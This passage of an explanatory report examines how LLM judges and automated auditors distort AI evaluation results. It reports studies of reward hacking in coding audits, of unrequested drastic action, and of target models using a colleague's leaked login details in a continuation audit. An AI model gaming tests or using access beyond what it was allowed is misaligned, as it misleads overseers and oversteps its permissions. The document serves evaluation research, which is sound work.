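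That figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong, because even a tiny preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical responses. A more realistic test compared responses from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's responses. The apology changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. The win rate rose by more than 2 points with eight judges and fell by 8 points with one, Command R. Making the responses longer without changing their meaning had almost no effect.

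Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which combine several judges' verdicts. The juries were less sensitive to wording and agreed better with humans, but even the best were still somewhat sensitive, perhaps because most of the judges shared the preference for apologies.

### Are newer judges less sensitive to style?

The judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But in the 2026 joint exercise by government institutes, judges still passed many responses that gave a warning and then the harmful content.

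Subramanian gave newer judges pairs of answers in which the better one had been rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning kept 9% of its original verdicts after the angry rewriting and 42% after the sad one. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept 9% and 21%. Making the worse answer cheerful changed few verdicts.

Some of these reversals may be reasonable. Subramanian told the judges to put correctness first, then following instructions, then helpfulness, and a user might well find a furious answer less helpful than a calm one. No humans judged the rewritten answers, so we don't know how many people would have changed their minds.

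However, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 also checked the rewritten answers against the originals. They agreed that at least 83% of the angry, fearful and sad versions had kept the final answer and the substance, and the judges' verdicts changed about as often when only those versions were counted. The models could evidently detect that the content was the same, but the tone still affected their choice of the better answer. A study of correctness may therefore work better with a narrower question than "Which answer is better?"

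Judges also respond to formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five judges compare answers in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type, with the same content in plain prose. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the markdown version minus the share in which it chose the prose, and the same measure for longer versions of an answer:

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
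|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people compared 30 of the markdown pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests most of these judges favor markdown more than people do. The judges' preference for longer answers didn't depend on length alone, since all five nearly always chose a complete answer over one that had been cut off.

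These judges are also no longer current, but elaborate answers can still mislead newer ones. In Subramanian's comparison, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was right 92% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate and 84% when the worse answer was. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%. When Kev-4B instead had to check whether each answer agreed with a reference, its accuracy in the same two cases was 82% and 84%. Checking against a reference works only for questions with a single checkable answer.

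None of these experiments tests whether judges treat an answer differently when it includes the model's reasoning. The results of such a test would be harder to interpret, because visible reasoning adds evidence as well as length, so a judge that changes its verdict after reading the reasoning may be correcting a mistake.

### When a new prompt changes the tone

Suppose a developer introduces a system prompt that makes a model more playful, raising the share of its responses that read like stories from 10% to 50%. The model still gives unsafe answers 20% of the time in either style. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the unsafe rate reported by HarmBench would fall from 34.1% to 29.6%, while the rate reported by LLaMA Guard would rise from 29.3% to 31.4%. Each judge's error rates for a given style are the same under both prompts, so the reported rates change only because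 the new prompt produces more stories.

Validating the judge on responses to the old prompt may not reveal this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge could agree with humans just by detecting apologies. It would then fail when a new prompt made the model apologise before giving harmful help, or refuse without apologising. In their tests, judges that agreed better with humans weren't necessarily less sensitive to wording.

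An evaluator also has to decide whether tone is part of what the study measures. A judge should take a warmer tone into account if the study tests whether users will like the new prompt better, but not if it tests whether the model gives less harmful help. In the second case, the evaluator can check the effect of tone by rewriting the old responses in the new tone, confirming that the content hasn't changed, and grading both versions. If the rewriting alone changes the unsafe rate by about as much as the new prompt did, the reported improvement may be due entirely to tone.

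## How much of a reported difference has turned out to be grading error?

To measure how much of a reported difference is grading error, researchers have to relabel the same responses with a better method and recalculate the difference. In the comparisons they have checked this way, grading error accounted for anywhere from almost none to all of the difference, and one judge reversed a nine-point gap. The new labels came from language models in one study, people in another, and mainly program tests in a third, and each source has its own weaknesses.

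### Pressing a model about things that don't exist

In the study of invented films, cities and scientists, Crayton tested whether pressure leads models to make more false claims. Six models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Claude Sonnet 5, answered 180 questions under six prompts. The pipeline of rules and a second judge graded the answers, and another language model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged responses that contained a false claim with the share of false claims the grader flagged.

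The pipeline's false-positive rate, however, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on the prompt. The table also shows the errors of Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the same responses as an alternative judge:

| Prompt | Responses with no false claim | Wrongly flagged by the pipeline | Wrongly flagged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 21 | 7 (33.3%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Soft cue | 38 | 1 (2.6%) | 1 (2.6%) |
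| Neutral | 25 | 1 (4.0%) | 0 |
| Existence | 32 | 3 (9.4%) | 3 (9.4%) |
| Confidence | 28 | 5 (17.9%) | 3 (10.7%) |
| Authority | 20 | 1 (5.0%) | 2 (10.0%) |

Claude's error rates were more even, but Claude was also one of the six models under test, so it graded some of its own answers. The sample is too small to establish that the pipeline's error rates differ, and a joint test of whether all six are equal gave p = 0.105. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two prompts would take, for each prompt, about 292 responses without a false claim.

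A second sample gives stronger evidence because it includes the same questions under every prompt. Crayton took 300 combinations of a model and a question, 50 for each model, and collected the responses to four follow-up prompts. The neutral prompt asks the model to reconsider its answer. The certainty prompt expresses confidence in the model's knowledge. The confidence prompt also insists that the thing exists and asks for an answer without hedging. The last prompt tells the model to assume that the thing exists and to answer directly. Mistral Large 3 and a second rater, MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 responses without seeing the pipeline's labels. The differences in the rate of false claims, in percentage points, were:

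| Comparison | Pipeline | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus assumed existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

By Mistral's labels, grading error accounts for 7.0 of the 9.3 points in the first row, or about three quarters. The 95% interval for that error runs from 1.3 to 12.8 points, so the true share could be as small as a seventh or as large as the whole difference. The remaining 2.3 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone relying on the pipeline would have concluded that expressing confidence in a model makes it invent more, but neither rater's labels establish that.

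The second difference keeps its sign, but the estimated error is 4.3 points by Mistral's labels and only 0.6 by MiniMax's. In the third comparison, the pipeline's errors under the two prompts nearly cancelled, at least by Mistral's labels. That result is robust, but it is weak evidence about pressure because the assumed-existence prompt permits such claims.

Crayton also calculated that erasing the difference in each of the three comparisons would require changing 7, 21 and 50 of Mistral's 600 labels, respectively. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of all labels, which would be about 28 in 600. If all those disagreements were errors in the same direction, they could erase the first two differences but not the third.

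No person labelled any of these responses. Two language models can agree and still share a mistake, so the study shows that other graders don't reproduce the pipeline's result for the certainty prompt, but it doesn't show that those graders are right.

### Safety failures that a judge had already flagged

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) checked reported safety failures against human labels. They applied five testing methods to four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and the researchers and paid annotators labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The labels ranged from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful if it was labelled 3 (partial compliance) or higher.

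The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but it gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step up the five-level scale. The top three levels therefore can't hold more than 60% of the responses, which is too few for a 78% harmful share. So nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged as harmful in this sample were harmless by the annotators' standard.

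That standard is debatable because the annotators rated whether a model tried to comply, even if its answer was wrong or useless. A judge that scores answers on whether they give usable help would disagree with the annotators about a confident but worthless answer, even when it has read the answer correctly.

The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful for each combination of model and testing method. The judges' average accuracy, which the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the cutoff for calling a response harmful wouldn't have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, one of the judges, JailJudge, had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the testing method.

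The HarmBench judge's accuracy also varied with the model. When the testers simply asked the harmful question, the judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each combination of model and method averages about 137 responses, which makes a single accuracy figure uncertain by roughly 8 points either way.

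#### Why "near chance" doesn't describe all outputs

The sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. It therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which other judges would also find easy, and over-represents responses that look harmful, whether or not they are. If a model gives 1,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 100, a second judge that is right on 55% of the flagged responses and 98% of the others is right on almost 94% overall.

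The selection also excludes every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the human labels can show that StrongREJECT overcounts, but not how much it undercounts or whether it misses more with some models than with others.

This matters for the paper's most striking result. In one comparison, the testing method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the missed cases. The full relationship is:

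true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity

Suppose one method has a reported success rate of 60% and the judge's precision on it is 30%, while the figures for another method are 40% and 50%. Multiplying each rate by its precision gives 18% and 20%, so the second method looks slightly more successful. But if the judge catches 60% of the harmful responses produced by the first method and 90% of those produced by the second, the true rates are 30% and 22%. The corrected ranking is right only if the judge's sensitivity differs little enough between methods, which can't be determined from these labels.

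Success rates also usually count requests, while precision describes individual responses. A request typically counts as a success if the judge flags any response to it, so a method that collects more responses gives the judge more chances to flag one wrongly. But several flags on one request are better evidence of success than one. If 22% of flags are correct and they are independent, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 71%, so multiplying the success rate by 22% would correct far too much. Flags on the same request probably tend to be right or wrong together, so the appropriate multiplier in this example lies somewhere between 22% and 71%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

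The judges also shared many errors. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong according to the human labels. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

The study gives good evidence that false alarms can inflate reported safety failures, by an amount that depends on the model and the testing method. It doesn't reliably estimate the size of the true differences between methods. The four judges it tested are small by current standards, and one uses Llama 2 13B.

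### New versions of coding agents

Program tests can label every output, including those a judge would have missed. Li used 35 entries from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported issues in real software. All the entries used the same simple agent program but differed in model, settings or program version. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) judged whether each agent's proposed fixes solved 250 issues, based on the issue descriptions and the fixes. According to the reference tests, the agents solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues.

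The judges accepted many fixes that failed the tests. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the failed fixes, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The rate varied between agents, with GPT-6 Sol accepting 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's.

False acceptance rose with the agent's ability. Li compared failed fixes for the same issue, so that differences in which issues the agents failed wouldn't affect the result. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. A follow-up on the same 250 issues tested eight entries that used a different agent program, OpenHands, and found an average correlation of 0.94.

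Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes, which would explain the pattern, but Li's data don't establish this. Li also tested whether agents can persuade judges to accept bad work, by randomising whether the judges saw the agent's closing message about its fix. Seeing the message changed their acceptance of failed fixes by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

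#### What happens to a decision about an upgrade?

Newer versions are usually stronger, so judges that are more easily fooled by stronger agents will tend to favour them. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of versions to compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons.

The judge's errors were detectably uneven in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In simulations where errors depended only on the issue and on whether the fix worked, about 1% of comparisons met the same standard. Uneven errors added an average of 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain, but the ordinary shrinkage caused by a weak judge removed about 4 points, leaving a net exaggeration of 2.8.

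The measured difference was too high or too low by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 in the worst case. These errors are large compared with the differences developers would be trying to measure, since half of those found by the tests were smaller than 5 points.

The judge and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge found a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive. In the other three, it missed an improvement that the tests established. One pair compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same model at a higher effort setting in a newer agent program. The tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +4.4, but two judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, reported significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. For the upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, all three judges reported a gain of 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed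 a gain of 4.0 points that was not significantly different from zero.

The tests favoured the new version in six of these eight upgrades, so the upgrades weren't necessarily bad. The judges' main error was overconfidence in small or uncertain gains.

No judge turned a significant improvement into a significant decline. The estimated difference had the wrong sign in 11 comparisons (18%), slightly less often than with simulated judges whose errors were even (21%). This makes sense if uneven errors usually favour the stronger agent, because such errors push the estimate towards the correct sign. But in the tests, none of the 20 new versions was significantly worse than the old one. The study therefore couldn't show how often a judge would approve a version that had clearly got worse, which is the mistake developers should worry about most.

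#### Can the tests be trusted?

The tests can be wrong too. They may accept an incomplete fix or reject a good one that differs from what the test's author expected. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 of the fixes without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result for 41 of 175 fixes (23%) that failed the tests but most judges accepted, and for 86 of 175 (49%) that passed but most judges rejected. When the judges and the tests all agreed, it differed for about 3%.

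Some of the apparent grading errors may be errors in the tests. Test errors probably don't explain why false acceptance rises with ability, because GPT-5.5 was no more likely to dispute the failures of stronger agents. But GPT-5.5 could miss the same errors as the judges, and it saw the maintainers' solution, which might have biased it against unusual fixes. Li prepared a review by two people, but they hadn't supplied any labels when the paper came out.

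The judges also had a harder task than some real graders do. They saw only the issue and the fix, and couldn't run the code or read how the agent had arrived at the fix. A judge that could do both might make fewer errors, or spread them more evenly across the conditions.

### A nine-point gap that changed direction

Li found a much larger distortion in a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 108 retail tasks four times, and the reference label depended on whether the shop's database was correct at the end. By that standard, Claude succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%, a gap of about 9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 16.0). Three judges also scored Claude higher but overstated the gap, at 11 to 21 points. Another judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o higher by 17.8 points (interval 11.8 to 24.1).

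The likely cause is a rule in the shop's policy that an agent shouldn't use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but the judges were told that a successful agent must follow the policy.

Across the retail tasks and a smaller set of airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and 236 of GPT-4o's, or an estimated 90% and 68% of each agent's successes. It cited the rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting Claude and in none of those for GPT-4o. If it had accepted every Claude conversation where it cited the rule, its rejection rate for Claude would have dropped to about 61%. The rule could therefore account for the whole difference between the two rates, although GPT-6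 Sol might have rejected some of those conversations anyway.

Whether this is a grading error depends on what the developer wants to know. GPT-6 Sol gave a poor estimate of how often each agent left the database correct, but it may have been right that Claude kept breaking the policy. More careful reading by the judge wouldn't remove its disagreement with the database check, because the two were measuring different things.

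GPT-6 Sol's grades were also very weakly related to the database result. Its Youden index on the retail tasks was 0.11, so even with equal error rates for both agents, it would have reduced the 9-point gap to about 1 point. That remaining point could offset very little of the error from its uneven treatment of the two agents.

When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the retail gap was off by just 0.5 points, because GPT-6 Sol's errors happened to offset those of the other judges. On the coding tasks, where the judges were biased in the same direction, a majority vote was off by 4.3 points on average, slightly more than the average single judge.

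### Web agents, where uneven error did little harm

Li also reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a public dataset in which experts labelled the work of agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. The sample contains 1,106 attempts by four agents, and 15 automatic graders had already scored them. All 15 were more likely to accept the failures of the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. All 15 were less likely to accept the failures of the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, by 6.7 points on average.

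Despite this, the graders put two agents in the wrong order in only 4 of 90 comparisons. Three of these were between GPT-4o and Claude, which were 1.7 points apart by the experts' labels. In the fourth, the grader was a set of fixed rules rather than a language model, and it reversed a gap of 9 points.

The graders' labels and the experts' labels led to different conclusions about statistical significance in 29 comparisons. In 27 of them, only the experts' labels showed a significant difference, and in the other two, only the grader's labels showed a significant decline. Simulated graders with the same accuracy but evenly spread errors led to a different conclusion in about half of all comparisons. The real graders' uneven errors may therefore have helped, because they favoured the strong agent and penalised the weak one, which partly offset the shrinkage in the measured difference.

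An evaluator can't count on this. GPT-6 Sol's errors favoured the weaker of the two customer-service agents. With only four web agents, the link between ability and false acceptance could be a coincidence. The experts' labels are also uncertain, since two experts agreed on only 89% of the 84 attempts they both labelled.

### Which differences survive?

Large differences are less likely than small ones to be grading error. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared 25 customer-service agents built on models from six providers. The main judge's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by task success rate. The judge preferred the worse agent in fewer than 1% of pairs whose success rates were at least 10 points apart, but in 31% of closer pairs, where chance would give 50%.

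The 31% has a 95% interval of about 12% to 50%. It also somewhat overstates the judge's mistakes, because sampling noise could have misordered some of the close pairs in the reference ranking. But more than half of the pairs among the better agents were this close, so the high overall correlation is a poor guide to how well the judge handles the choices developers are most likely to face. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, similarly found that the data behind agent leaderboards often isn't enough to determine which of two closely ranked agents is better.

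A large reported difference can still be grading error if the judge and the reference define success differently. A 12-point difference would have exceeded the worst distortion in Li's coding comparisons, but GPT-6 Sol's verdict on the retail agents was almost 27 points from the reference. Using human labels doesn't guarantee that the definitions match. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate how satisfying 150 conversations were. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings carried essentially no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

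A result is also less vulnerable to grading error when judges decide only a small part of it. In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. They regraded the emails and notes with three judges, each of which agreed with human labels on 400 items at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.81. Changing the judge moved the pass rate by at most 2.4 points, and the agents ranked the same under all three judges and the human labels.

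This ranking had three advantages. The agents' overall scores were spread out, from 10.8% to 49.2%. Programs did about 89% of the checks, for example by looking up the value in a spreadsheet cell, and all the agents attempted the same tasks. But the top three scored within 1.2 points of one another, which is probably too close to establish their order whichever labels the researchers use.

The check supports comparisons between languages less well than it supports the ranking of agents. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.4% in American English and 38.6% in Chinese. Ranaldi and colleagues report the judges' agreement with people only as an average over all languages, and a judge could be less accurate in Chinese without changing the ranking of the agents. The Chinese tasks also aren't translations of the English ones and may be harder. Ranaldi and colleagues warn against attributing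 such gaps to language alone.

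## What happens when the auditor, and not only the judge, varies in skill?

In an automated audit, language models write the test as well as grade it. If the auditor, which writes the test, is less skilled in one condition, the model under test may get fewer chances to misbehave there and so look safer, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Checking the judge's labels won't reveal the problem, because the labels are correct.

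### How an automated audit works

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used tool for such audits. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 ready-made test ideas.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, in which a researcher describes the behaviour or scenario to test. For example, the researcher might want to test whether a coding agent will make a project's checks report success when it can't get its work to pass them. The auditor plans a scenario and writes a system prompt for the target, the model under test. It then plays the user, invents tools for the target, and makes up what they return, such as the contents of a file. If one approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. Finally, a judge scores the transcript.

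The files and the company usually don't exist outside the conversation, so what the target sees depends on how well the auditor writes.

### How a weaker auditor makes a model look safer

Let e be the share of audits in which the target actually misbehaved. The judge then reports:

measured rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × false-positive rate

This is the earlier formula for a measured rate, with e in place of the true rate. But e depends on the auditor as well as the target. In the simplest case, e is the share of audits that give the target a real opportunity to misbehave, multiplied by the share of those opportunities the target takes.

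Suppose the target takes 30% of its opportunities in both English and Swahili, but the auditor creates one in 80% of English audits and only 40% of Swahili audits. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both languages. With 1,000 audits in each (the numbers are invented), the counts would be:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with a real opportunity | 800 | 400 |
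| Audits in which the target misbehaves | 240 | 120 |
| Misbehaving audits the judge flags | 216 | 108 |
| Clean audits the judge flags | 38 | 44 |
| **All audits the judge flags** | **254** | **152** |

The target would look 10 points safer in Swahili, although it is equally likely to misbehave in both languages when given the opportunity. A perfect judge would report 24% in English and 12% in Swahili, widening the false gap to 12 points. Even if the target took 50% of its opportunities in Swahili, its measured rate there would be only 22.0%, still below the 25.4% measured in English.

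Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a real case of missed opportunities. The developers rewrote the seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Several targets then scored lower for taking unrequested drastic action. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed them.

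An unskilled auditor may also write an unconvincing scenario, and a target that suspects a test may behave better than usual. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 created more realistic audits than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving an auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases also raised how often a judge comparing audits with real sessions mistook the audit for the real one, from 4.6% to 32.8%. But the target's rate of reward hacking, which here means passing a test by a trick instead of doing the work, didn't change significantly. With 50 audits for each version, the study could have missed a moderate change.

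### The same models under different auditors

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much an audit's result depends on the information the auditor has. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. All the audits involved coding. In one condition, the auditor could browse an open-source codebase. In another, it could read transcripts of the target's work on a related benchmark, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper.

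The researchers planned 20 audits for each combination, and averaged three judges' scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores for reward hacking were:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

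The targets were the same throughout, but DeepSeek's average ranged from 1.4 to 7.0 and Grok's from 1.3 to 9.1. No human checked the scores, so some of the variation may come from the judges.

The transcripts probably weren't the main reason for the higher scores in the last column. In a follow-up, giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the rise. The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. This may have given the auditors an idea for a scenario. When Slater and colleagues used seeds written by Kissane and colleagues, the transcripts no longer raised the scores. That fits this explanation, because those seeds already tell the auditor to include an impossible test.

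The codebase lowered the scores when Grok was the auditor. GPT-5.6's scores were already near the minimum, so they had little room to fall. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, in which case the lower scores would reflect a worse test. Or the targets may have behaved better because the scenario was more realistic, in which case the lower scores might be a better estimate of how they behave in ordinary use. The judges' realism ratings did rise in both of Grok's pairs, from 6.8 to 8.3 with DeepSeek as the target and from about 6.3 to 7.5 with Grok as the target.

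Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance, but the results for particular pairs still changed. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok scored 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok scored 5.0. The reversed gap of 0.9 could easily be chance, but the two scores moved in opposite directions by more than chance would usually explain. Using the same auditor for two models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since its scenarios may suit one model better.

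Slater and colleagues recommend piloting an audit with several auditors. If a difference appears with all of them, it is less likely to be a quirk of one auditor. But the auditors can share a weakness. Two auditors that both write poor Swahili might agree that a model is safe in Swahili when neither has tested it properly.

### Audits that produce no score

An auditor may complete audits in some conditions and refuse in others. When Slater and colleagues tested harmful compliance, a safeguard flagged their calls to GPT-5.6, one of the auditors, as a possible cybersecurity risk, and the model refused. It refused when given no extra material and when given the transcripts, but not when given the codebase. The researchers left GPT-5.6's audits out of that analysis. Including them would have meant averaging the codebase condition over two auditors and the others over only one, so any difference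 between the auditors could have looked like an effect of the codebase.

Judges refuse too. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge but replaced it with the panel of three open models because it refused so often. Refusals can bias a comparison because a judge may be most likely to refuse to grade the transcripts with the most harmful content.

Suppose a target misbehaves in 30 of 100 audits in English and 30 of 100 in Swahili, and the judge correctly labels every transcript it agrees to grade. The judge refuses to grade half of the misbehaving transcripts in English but only a tenth of them in Swahili, and it grades all the clean ones. If the researcher drops the refusals, the measured misbehavior rate is 15 out of 85 (17.6%) in English and 27 out of 97 (27.8%) in Swahili, a gap of about 10 points caused entirely by the missing transcripts.

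In general, dropping audits changes the odds of misbehaviour, e / (1 − e), as follows:

odds after dropping = true odds × (1 − m₁) / (1 − m₀)

Here m₁ is the share of misbehaving audits that are lost, and m₀ is the share of clean audits that are lost. Losing a few audits can therefore distort the rate more than losing many, if the few are mostly misbehaving ones. A researcher usually doesn't know either share, but can work out the lowest and highest possible rates, as with transcripts too long to grade. In the example, the rate is between 15% and 30% in English and between 27% and 30% in Swahili, so the data are compatible with no difference.

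Counting failed audits as good behaviour can also distort the result. In one of Slater and colleagues' sycophancy audits, Grok wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, so no audit took place, and the run got the minimum score of 1. The 20 runs in that group averaged 7.40, compared with 7.62 for the runs with the benchmark transcripts. Excluding the failed run raises the first average by a third of a point, to 7.74, which turns a slight rise with the transcripts into a slight fall, though neither difference means much.

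Two more audits were dropped because their transcripts were too long for one of the three judges. Both came from the group in which GPT-5.6 audited DeepSeek for reward hacking after reading the benchmark transcripts.

Some missing verdicts are easy to recover. In the follow-up with Kissane and colleagues' seeds, 20 of 720 judgments contained no readable answer. Repeating the requests recovered 19 of them, and the researchers recorded the last one as missing, not as "no".

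### Do auditors work as well in other languages and subjects?

There is little direct evidence. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) argues that automated testers lack the cultural and idiomatic knowledge to write realistic prompts in these languages. But its experiments use single prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and it leaves longer conversations to future work.

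Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, found that using a weaker model to plan their tests lowered the average harm score across English, Ukrainian and Telugu from about 70% to 59%, while using weaker judges made little difference. Scores fell by 10 to 13 points in each language, so the weaker planner would have distorted each language's score much more than the comparison between languages.

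Customer-service tests provide some indirect evidence, because a language model plays the customer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, had the simulated customer write in either English or Chinese. Agents' overall success didn't differ detectably between the two languages, but one agent sometimes stalled, giving at least five nearly empty replies in a row. In retail tasks it stalled in 6.5% of conversations in English and 13.1% in Chinese. In airline tasks the rates were 9.7% in English and 4.3% in Chinese, so an evaluator who extrapolated from retail would have predicted the wrong direction.

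The model that plays the customer also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The researchers then had real people do a sample of the tasks. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across six levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated customers differed from these groups' rates by an average of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Part of both differences is probably noise, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs per task. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would have missed the 11-point gap between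 the two groups.

Evidence on specialist subjects is even scarcer. The audits by Slater and colleagues and the main experiments by Kissane and colleagues involved coding, so they can't show whether an auditor that writes a convincing software project can also write a convincing hospital record or legal file.

### Starting from a real conversation

Giving the auditor less to invent can reduce its influence. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) start each audit from a real coding session, which a language model cuts at a natural point. The part before the cut becomes a fixed prefix. The auditor then continues the conversation for up to three exchanges, steering it towards one behaviour, and the judge scores only what the target does after the cut.

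They used the same 100 sessions to test three models for three kinds of overstepping, making 900 audits in all. In a sample of 90, a judge picked the continued session as more realistic than another real session 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits written from scratch. Nearly all of the variation in realism was between sessions rather than between targets or seeds.

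A realistic prefix doesn't guarantee that the target will have an opportunity to misbehave. In one scenario, the target's own login fails while a colleague's login details sit in a nearby file. Targets used the colleague's details in 1% to 6% of audits, but in some audits they never ran a command that would have revealed those details. If only 20 of 100 audits had offered an opportunity, a 6% rate would mean that the target used the details in 30% of the audits where it could. Lim and Neo accept losing some opportunities in exchange for realism, because a more forceful auditor would make the trap easier to notice.

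The fixed prefix also creates a mismatch, because every session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but none of the targets was a Claude model. A target may detect that another model wrote "its" earlier messages and behave differently. The auditor and the judges were all DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may also have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the three targets.

An evaluator could reduce the auditor's role further by adding one scripted request to a real session. Every target would then get the same test, but the test would miss behaviour that appears only after several exchanges.

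Comparing languages this way would be harder, because Lim and Neo used only sessions with English prompts. Real Swahili sessions would probably involve different tasks, while translating the English ones could change what they test. Whichever prefixes an evaluator uses, someone who reads the language well should check how often the target had a real opportunity to misbehave, separately from whether it did.

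## What can be detected without human labels?

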